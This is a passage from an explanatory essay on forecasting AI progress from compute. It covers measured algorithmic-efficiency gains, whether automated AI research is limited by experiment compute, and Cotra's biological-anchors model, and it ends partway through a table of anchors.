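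Gains from newer methods are easiest to measure at a level of performance the old method has already reached. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of newer image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and counted the operations each needed. By 2019, the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law at its original rate would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

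The figure of 44 is somewhat sensitive to how the networks were trained. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. If its developers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the size of the training steps shrank over time in the newer networks. This small adjustment often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, though it changed the networks' final accuracy little.

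"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports faster progress in machine translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute. Its Go comparison covers only two programs, both from DeepMind. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute about a year later, but one group's improvement over a year is poor evidence for a long-run rate.

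All these measurements show how little compute new methods need to reach an old result, whereas Yudkowsky's challenge is about whether old methods could have reached a new result with more compute. Hernandez and Brown had considered a similar question, what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but gave it up because nobody can observe the answer. They suggest that one could approximate it by asking clever physicists and mathematicians who don't know modern machine learning to work on the same problems without access to its results, but that would be very expensive.

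"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" suggests that its method may miss the largest gains. AlexNet did something no earlier system had done, and the paper does not estimate how much compute an earlier system would have needed to match it. It argues that such new capabilities might represent gains of 100 times or more, which its 44-fold estimate would not include.

### A trend across 231 language models

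For language models, researchers have tried to estimate the gain statistically. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed 231 models from the years 2012 to 2023, using their scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and a collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from a formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

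N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and A, B, α and β are constants. Factors that multiply N and D, and grow exponentially with the year of publication, represent better methods. A model from 2020 therefore counts as larger, and as trained on more data, than an otherwise identical model from 2015.

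In their preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A similar rate extended from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. They call this extrapolation naive because no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

These results can't show that knowledge works as a multiplier, because that assumption is built into the formula. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, as they would if newer methods made better use of extra compute. These versions predicted the results of models left out of the fit almost as well as the preferred version, so the data hardly distinguish a constant gain from a growing one. Developers also scaled up their models while improving their methods, which makes the two effects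 hard to separate. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for this overlap could reduce the estimate by about an order of magnitude.

The rate also depends on which earlier model's loss later models have to match. Ho and colleagues looked directly at models that matched each loss and found that the compute needed halved every 6 months for GPT-2's loss, every 7 months for that of DeepMind's Gopher, and every 15 months for that of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. They preferred their statistical estimate partly because of this variation.

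*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025, measures progress by test scores instead of prediction error. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their statistical model rates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty with a single number, and predicts scores from the difference between the two. This lets them compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Their estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

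One might expect a higher figure from test scores, because scores on mathematics or programming problems include improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which Ho and colleagues deliberately left out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the change from conventional models to ones that reason at length was equivalent to using about ten times more initial training compute. Such models also use much more compute for each answer, which a measure based on training compute does not include.

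### Taking a transformer apart

If methods really improved 22,000-fold, researchers should be able to identify which improvements were responsible. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and compared versions that differed in one component. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

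| Change to a small transformer | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Using a newer way of representing the positions of words | 1.44 |
| Using a newer function inside the layers | 1.17 |
| Changing how the size of the training steps shrinks over time | under 1.05 |

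Testing improvements one by one and multiplying the results overestimates their combined effect. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 gives a 3.55-fold compute saving, but a transformer with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in the original. An old component can likewise hurt performance more in a modern network than in one built from other components of its time.

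They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer processes all the tokens at once. With every tested improvement included, the transformer reached the chosen loss with 7.9 times less compute. Rough estimates from other papers for better data, improved ways of splitting text into tokens, and a technique called mixture of experts raise the total to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than the 22,000.

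The missing factor could come from gains that grow with scale. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss each type reached at each level of compute. After subtracting 1.9 for the loss that no model can remove, they found that the transformer's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−0.067), where C is compute. By these exponents, the transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute to halve its remaining loss, and the LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much.

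By the formula above, the transformer's gain grows roughly as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, which is harder. At the compute typical of 2017, it needs about 77 times as much. The transformer with four older components improved almost as fast with scale as the modern one, with an exponent of 0.089. This suggests that updating those four components gave roughly the same modest gain at every size, and that most of the growth in the transformer's gain comes from replacing the LSTM.

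Choosing the right balance between model size and data brings a further gain. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, a laboratory with 100 times more compute would make its model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times more data. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model in 2022 showed that both should grow about equally, which here means about tenfold each. A developer who follows the older rule gets further from the best balance as the budget grows. Ho and colleagues put the gain from the correction at 1.75 times for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times for Google's much larger PaLM.

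Extending these trends to a typical budget of 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues obtained a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer;
- 3.7 from balancing size and data correctly;
- 2.6 from everything else they counted, including a factor of 2 for mixture of experts.

The first two gains multiply to about 1,300, or 3.1 of the total's 3.5 orders of magnitude. This is the 88% they attribute to changes that depend on scale. The 88% is a share of the gain they could reconstruct, which is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. They suggest that better data or many small improvements could explain the difference, or that their exponents could be slightly wrong.

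### How far the curves can be trusted

The figure of 352 relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiment had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still match the experiment at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the 22,000 that the study was meant to explain.

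The LSTM could also be better than the experiment suggests. It had only one layer, and although Gundlach and colleagues got worse results with two layers at every size, a much larger LSTM might still benefit from more layers. They note that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was inherently worse than newer procedures for training transformers, until one group found settings that almost closed the gap.

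On the other hand, the LSTM benefited from knowledge from after 2017. It used GPT-2's method of splitting text into tokens and had plenty of web text. Dropout was good practice in 2017 and had helped Karpathy's digit reader, but here it raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. Builders limited to what was known in 2017 might have needed even more compute than the experiment implies.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested whether improvements work equally well at different model sizes. They trained versions of GPT-2's design with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three improvements that they expected to help at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger. Two others, which change how the transformer compares tokens and are mainly useful for long texts or large models, made the smaller model less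 efficient, and one of them nearly doubled the compute it needed. Both did almost no harm in the larger model.

These results are weak evidence for a trend because they cover only two model sizes and fairly short training runs. The figures for the two techniques in the larger model are also inconsistent. Both versions reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should count as a gain by the paper's definition, but the paper lists them as small losses of efficiency. The fall from 3.5 to 1.8 doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that gains measured in a small model may shrink in a larger one.

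Estimates of the gain from mixture of experts depend heavily on the comparison used. The technique divides part of a network into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Sanderson and colleagues estimate its gain at 7 to 11 times. The higher figure comes from comparing the training times of two companies' models, which differed in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed more closely matched comparisons and put the gain at 2 or less. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky had used the technique as an example of how AI might become cheaper to train, but said he didn't really expect it to succeed. Developers now use it in many of their largest models.

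### GPT-2 and Go

Nobody has trained an LSTM with enough computing power to show whether it could match GPT-2, but the estimated gains in computing efficiency from replacing older networks with a transformer all exceed the factor of two in Yudkowsky's challenge.

| Source | Estimated gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7) | Statistical fit to published language models |
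| Sanderson and colleagues | 20 to 50 | Translation results from the paper that introduced the transformer |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 77 at 2017 compute, 352 at 2023 compute | Extrapolation from small models |

GPT-2 was released between 2017 and 2023. If the extrapolation is roughly right, an LSTM would have needed about 100 times GPT-2's compute, or more, to match it. The lowest estimate is the least informative about scale, because the statistical fit assumes that being a transformer lowers a model's loss by the same percentage at every size. Any advantage that grew as models got larger may therefore have been counted as general progress over time.

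Yudkowsky was therefore probably right that twice the compute would not have been enough. But the LSTM's loss kept falling throughout the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, though more slowly than the transformer's. So for GPT-2, extra compute probably could have replaced the missing knowledge, but it would have taken much more than Cotra's model implied.

Using a hundred times more compute would also have required about ten times as much text, if model size and data grew equally. And because an LSTM has to process the tokens of a passage in order, it can't spread the work over many processors as easily as a transformer can. Training might therefore have taken impractically long even for a laboratory that could afford the compute. An LSTM that matched GPT-2's average loss might still have lacked some of GPT-2's abilities. Ho and colleagues note that the transformer's advantage might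 be larger in tests on passages of more than 1,000 tokens than in tests on shorter ones.

There is no known test of Yudkowsky's claim for Go. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up DQN, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned to play video games, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute or worse to reach AlphaGo's level. They offer this figure as an illustration, without calculating it, and DQN is seven years too recent for the challenge. The previous section's informal report that older Go programs can't reach even a strong amateur level on large computing clusters also suggests that more computing power would not easily have made up for older methods. An easy first step would be to run the best programs of 2006 at several speeds and see whether their playing strength keeps rising or levels off.

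The size of the challenge also depends on how fast compute requirements are assumed to fall. If they halve every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the allowance for GPT-2 rises from twice its compute to eight times, and the allowance for Go rises from between 8 and 16 times AlphaGo's compute to nearly 12,000 times. Yudkowsky's examples count much less against this rate than against Cotra's slower one, which would have made her forecast too late if nothing else in it was wrong. But even 12,000 times AlphaGo's compute would not be enough if the methods of 2006 level off below professional play.

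### Progress compared with what?

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more compute. If the baseline is an LSTM, the laboratory's methods seem to improve by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. They show no improvement from year to year when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, since the gain over it stays at a factor of 2.

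Small projects may also have gained much less from better methods than large ones. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods could have improved only about 20-fold in total over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give. A university group and a leading laboratory could both measure algorithmic progress correctly and get answers that differ by a factor of more than 100.

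Effective compute has the same ambiguity. By their figures, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023 has about 4 × 10^25 effective FLOP if the reference method is an LSTM, but only 2.6 × 10^22 if it is an ordinary modern transformer. Forecasting the next decade requires knowing how much better future methods will be than today's when trained with more compute than anyone has yet used. A rate of progress measured against the LSTM doesn't provide that, even if it describes the past accurately.

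## Whether finding better methods itself takes computing power

The condition A(t) ≥ R(K(t)) treats hardware and knowledge as separate quantities, but researchers learn which methods work partly by running experiments on computers. If their knowledge could grow only as fast as their computing power, a forecast of hardware would also be a forecast of knowledge, and a capability beyond today's methods could not be achieved without more chips. But if researchers could learn just as well with the machines they have, the capability might become achievable on existing hardware, and counting chips would not help predict when.

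Finding a better method took a lot of computing power in only some of the earlier cases. LeCun's group could have shifted its training images by one pixel in 1989 if somebody had thought of it, but Stockfish's developers relied on thousands of test games that would have taken far too long on a 1995 desktop.

### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much computing power researchers used to develop methods that later proved useful. He listed 36 innovations in initial training that were used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only to test a single component. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips when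 the paper gave it.

Some of the totals are small. Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight graphics chips. Training GPT-3 took nearly 8,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that the results are still good. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware at once. The developers of ZeRO, which divides the contents of memory among many chips during training, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

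Among the innovations that took more than a negligible amount of computing power to develop, the FLOP used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware used slightly more than doubled each year. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible if a government had limited researchers' computing power. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half, and so would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps might have even less effect than these estimates suggest, because researchers could run smaller experiments or run their chips for longer. At perfect efficiency, eight H100s could do about 2.5 × 10^23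 FLOP in a year, more than any of the innovations required except one.

### What a count of innovations can miss

The half that would have survived is mostly the older half. If GPT-2's training compute was about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, Barnett's list divides as follows:

| Date of innovation | Number on the list | Number within the GPT-2 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

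The later researchers may have used more computing power than they needed, since they had bigger machines and no reason to limit their use. One entry from 2024 is DeepSeek's check of a method already on the list. Even so, the table is weak evidence that a cap at GPT-2's level would still allow half of *future* innovations. The result for eight H100s is even less informative about recent work, because 13 entries have no hardware figure, including all eight from 2024. If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects a typical innovation to take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what the largest training runs used in 2025.

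The list also contains only successes. Suppose a hundred ideas look good in small experiments, and only large training runs show which five of them keep working. If we count only the original experiments, all five will seem to have needed little compute, but nobody could have picked them out without the large runs. Barnett acknowledges that he leaves out failed experiments and later tests at scale. Both could take a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. The company evidently thought the experiments were worth the money, though it might have learned much of the same from fewer.

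A count of innovations also gives each one the same weight. The experiments behind Chinchilla's balance of model size and data took about 10^23 FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as those behind the transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer brought a much larger gain. So the computing power used to develop an innovation is a poor guide to its importance, and a single discovery from small experiments can matter more than a dozen from large ones.

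The transformer took little compute to find, but most of its gain over the LSTM appears only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show why this matters. In both, A now stands for the quality of the methods and T for training compute. If capability equals A × T, better methods help on any machine. If it equals min(A, T) × T, where "min" means the smaller of the two, they help only until A reaches T. With A and T both at 10, the second formula gives a capability of 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless T also rises, so under this formula a major discovery would change little on existing hardware.

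The second formula is deliberately extreme. Researchers may also have found methods that favour large scale *because* computing power was growing so fast. They had little reason to look for methods they couldn't use or test. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

### The hardware lottery

Hardware also influences which ideas people pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. She uses examples from early computer science to argue that such lotteries have delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures.

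Neural networks are a plausible example of a method whose promise was hard to see without enough computing power. LeCun's digit reader of 1989 and AlexNet of 2012 belong to the same family of designs, and anyone who judged that family during those 23 years by what it could do on ordinary machines would have underrated it. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics cards. Engineers had designed these chips for video games, which require the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once, and a layer of a neural network needs much the same kind of arithmetic. AlexNet's developers also had more than a million labelled photographs, so hardware doesn't explain all of its success.

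The transformer's parallel design may have benefited similarly. Its advantage over the LSTM would probably have been smaller on a machine with a single fast processor.

If this is right, knowledge depends on the kind of hardware available as well as the number of FLOP/s. A neglected method might work well on chips that nobody has built in quantity. Hooker warns that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue unusual ideas. More hardware of the current kind may therefore speed up work on current methods while making alternatives harder to try.

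### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

The dispute over whether research needs more computing power has become most intense about AI systems that could do all the work of AI researchers. Such systems might find better methods, use them to build better AI researchers, or more of them, on the same chips, and then find new methods faster. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think this acceleration could plausibly happen even without more hardware.

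For automated AI research to keep accelerating, it would have to overcome diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Economists measure these returns with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, better software adds research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. But in the past, computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. If the growth in computing power caused much of the progress, more research labour alone would achieve less than these estimates suggest.

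Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that the need to run experiments would probably slow the process. Among the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest improvement in software, each about three to four times a year. Researchers have also automated parts of their work before, with tools such as programming libraries and coding assistants, and science did not suddenly speed up. Both observations give the argument some support, but neither shows how well more thinking could make up for fewer experiments.

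Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. It measures how easily one input to production can replace another. In a restaurant with one stove, a second cook helps somewhat and a tenth hardly at all, so cooks and stoves have a low elasticity. A common formula is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, all relative to today. The constant α sets how much each input counts, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

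When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so if K stays at 1 and α is one half, Y can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, this limit is 2^5, or 32. An unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster than today.

| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
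| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |

Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, close to the second row. At that value, it argues, the acceleration would die out before software became even ten times more efficient. It acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research and that the evidence is poor. It thinks an acceleration driven by software alone is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

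### Can thinking replace experiments?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replied that economists typically estimate ρ from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. Their data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in how smart or fast workers are. Estimates of ρ also tend to move closer to zero when firms have time to reorganise production around a plentiful input, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research within days or weeks.

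These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but most of them don't show what the right figure is. Davidson thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds the lower ceilings implausible. Researchers with unlimited time to think could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software, and he thinks all this would probably make progress at least ten times faster. That is a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and someone who believes in a ceiling of six can disagree. He also says that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown by far more than a thousandfold, but at a thousandfold the formula already gives a speed of 10 for ρ = −0.2 and 32 for ρ = 0.

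Davidson's more useful argument is that researchers need to run a certain number of experiments, and a method that halves the compute needed for a given model lets them run twice as many with models of that kind. A critic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better methods don't increase their number because laboratories use the gains to train better models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed.

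Barnett's figures fit this reply. The compute behind published innovations grew about 2.5 times a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year for training runs. So the original experiments became smaller relative to the models that eventually used the innovations. But the number of researchers was also growing quickly, and this may have made up for the shortage of large experiments. That would mean that people can replace such experiments to some degree, but not that they could do so a thousand times over.

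Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs replace each other easily, the companies should have shifted strongly towards computing. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that computing power is not a hard limit. They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments at nearly the scale of the largest models. Under that assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more such experiments.

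The data don't show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of its training compute. In the second calculation, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The estimate cited earlier, that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, is also very far from a third, although the two figures may be based on different ways of separating research from training.

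Even allowing for limits on compute, Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements will increase effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. This estimate is closer to Epoch AI's "unlikely" than their disagreement might suggest.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI now speeds up AI research, instead of estimating the elasticity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. A 1% increase in effective compute raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. They assume that methods improve in proportion to research effort, because both have been growing about threefold a year. For progress to speed up with human labour and computing power held fixed, a gain of 0.065 points must therefore raise research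 effort by more than 1%, which is equivalent to more than about 15% per full point.

The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI assistance had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, whereas 15% a point would have required more than a ninefold gain. Even 9% may be too high, because the engineers probably overestimated their own gain and research output rises by less than individual productivity. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones did.

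The threshold is at least as uncertain as the figure Cunningham and colleagues compare it with. They also cite an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year if everything developers do after initial training is counted. Using ten instead of three, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the same 9% would then be enough. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They think a rapid and extended acceleration can't be ruled out.

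In a direct test of AI agents as researchers, their progress slowed early. The test was based on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, and the most active contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones.

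Experiments in this contest take little computing power, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain why the agents stopped. The volunteers' 33-fold gain also shows that people can discover a lot with small training runs, at least about how to train small models. The same improvements may or may not help a model a million times larger.

### Observations that would help to decide

The most direct test would be for a laboratory to give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A laboratory could save money by adding AI labour instead of people, or it could ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Davidson's view would gain support if doubling the researchers alone achieved nearly as much as doubling both, and Epoch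 AI's would if doing so achieved almost nothing.

A less controlled version of this test is already under way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI labour can replace experiments, OpenAI's methods should soon improve faster than its computing power for experiments grows. If they improve no faster than before, either the AI systems contribute little or experiments limit progress. Outsiders can't tell which is happening, because laboratories have published little about the training compute of their models since 2024.

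A long pause in the growth of computing power would be more revealing. If methods kept improving at the same rate, that would show that researchers can keep learning from the machines they have, while a sharp slowdown would suggest that past progress depended on ever larger experiments. Laboratories could also publish how their ideas ranked in small experiments and in large ones. If the rankings usually agreed, a government or company that counted only large clusters would miss much of the important research.

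## How a compute-based forecast is built

Nobody has measured how strongly a shortage of computing power limits AI research, but forecasters can still calculate a date by making an assumption about it. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a long draft written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. Cotra estimates when an AI project could first afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies were running, for example by raising economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

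Her procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the compute requirement with the knowledge of 2020, R(K(2020)), as a probability distribution.
2. Lower the requirement each year to allow for better methods.
3. Project how many FLOP a dollar will buy.
4. Project how much somebody would spend on one training run. Multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar gives the available compute, A(t).
5. For each year, find how much of the distribution lies at or below A(t). This is the probability that somebody can afford the training run by then.

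According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra spent most of her time on the first step and relatively little on the other inputs. The distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra puts most weight on three of her six estimates, which treat a transformative model as a larger version of the neural networks of 2020. These estimates start from the brain's computation, which she puts at about 10^15 FLOP/s. She assumes that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words when reading. The factor of ten is her judgement. Machines tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but AlphaStar seemed to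 her roughly as sophisticated as a bee and used about as much computation as a bee's brain.

She then needs the number of parameters. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and she expects a model working at human speed to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. She settles on about 30 operations per parameter per second. That gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the synapses in a human brain. The compute requirement is then

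training FLOP = F × H × cP^α.

F is the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The term cP^α is the number of training examples, with c about 1,700 and α about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. H is the length of each example in subjective seconds, which she calls the effective horizon. It is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The horizon is one word for a model that predicts text, but it might be years for a model that runs a company.

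Cotra considers any horizon from one second to several years plausible, and calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She divides the range from one second to 10^9 seconds (32 years) into short, medium and long horizons, each covering three orders of magnitude. The middle of the medium range is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. Putting that into the formula gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Combining the full distributions instead of single values gives her a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

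Her case for long horizons starts from how slowly AI models learn. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. She thinks a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Researchers have used much the same hand-written learning procedure for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she expects training itself would have to find a better one. Evolution presumably found ours by selecting among animals that lived for months or years, so a natural first guess for H is months or years.

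The horizon could turn out shorter in several ways. People can reward a model for actions they expect to turn out well, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can also learn the short steps of a long argument separately. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20 minutes, because its quick fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

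When training mixes short and long tasks, the compute estimate depends on the proportions. Suppose a fraction q of the training examples are one-second tasks, the same fraction of the remainder are ten-second tasks, and so on up to 32-year tasks. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and the compute requirement is about 150,000 times larger. In 2020 nobody had a good way to choose between these values.

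### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra bases the lifetime anchor on the computation one brain does in its first 32 years, about 10^24 FLOP. She multiplies this by 1,000 because AI models need far more examples than people and babies are born with useful knowledge from evolution. Even so, the anchor implies that a company could probably have trained a transformative model by 2020 for a billion dollars or less, and none had. She therefore rules out requirements below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar and gives less probability to those between that and 10^27 FLOP. This raises the anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

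The genome anchor keeps the brain's rate of operation but assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. It also assumes horizons of one to 32 years, similar to the length of the generations over which evolution selected. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact model, in which each parameter would govern millions of operations a second. She also has some evidence against it. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so if genome size set the cost, somebody could have spent two or three million dollars to train a small model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. Nobody had done so by 2020, which fits better with the $200 million that her neural network formula gives.

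The evolution anchor counts the operations of every animal's nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumes about 10^21 creatures alive at any moment, each doing about as much computation as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's operations from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
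| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, genome-sized parameter count, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
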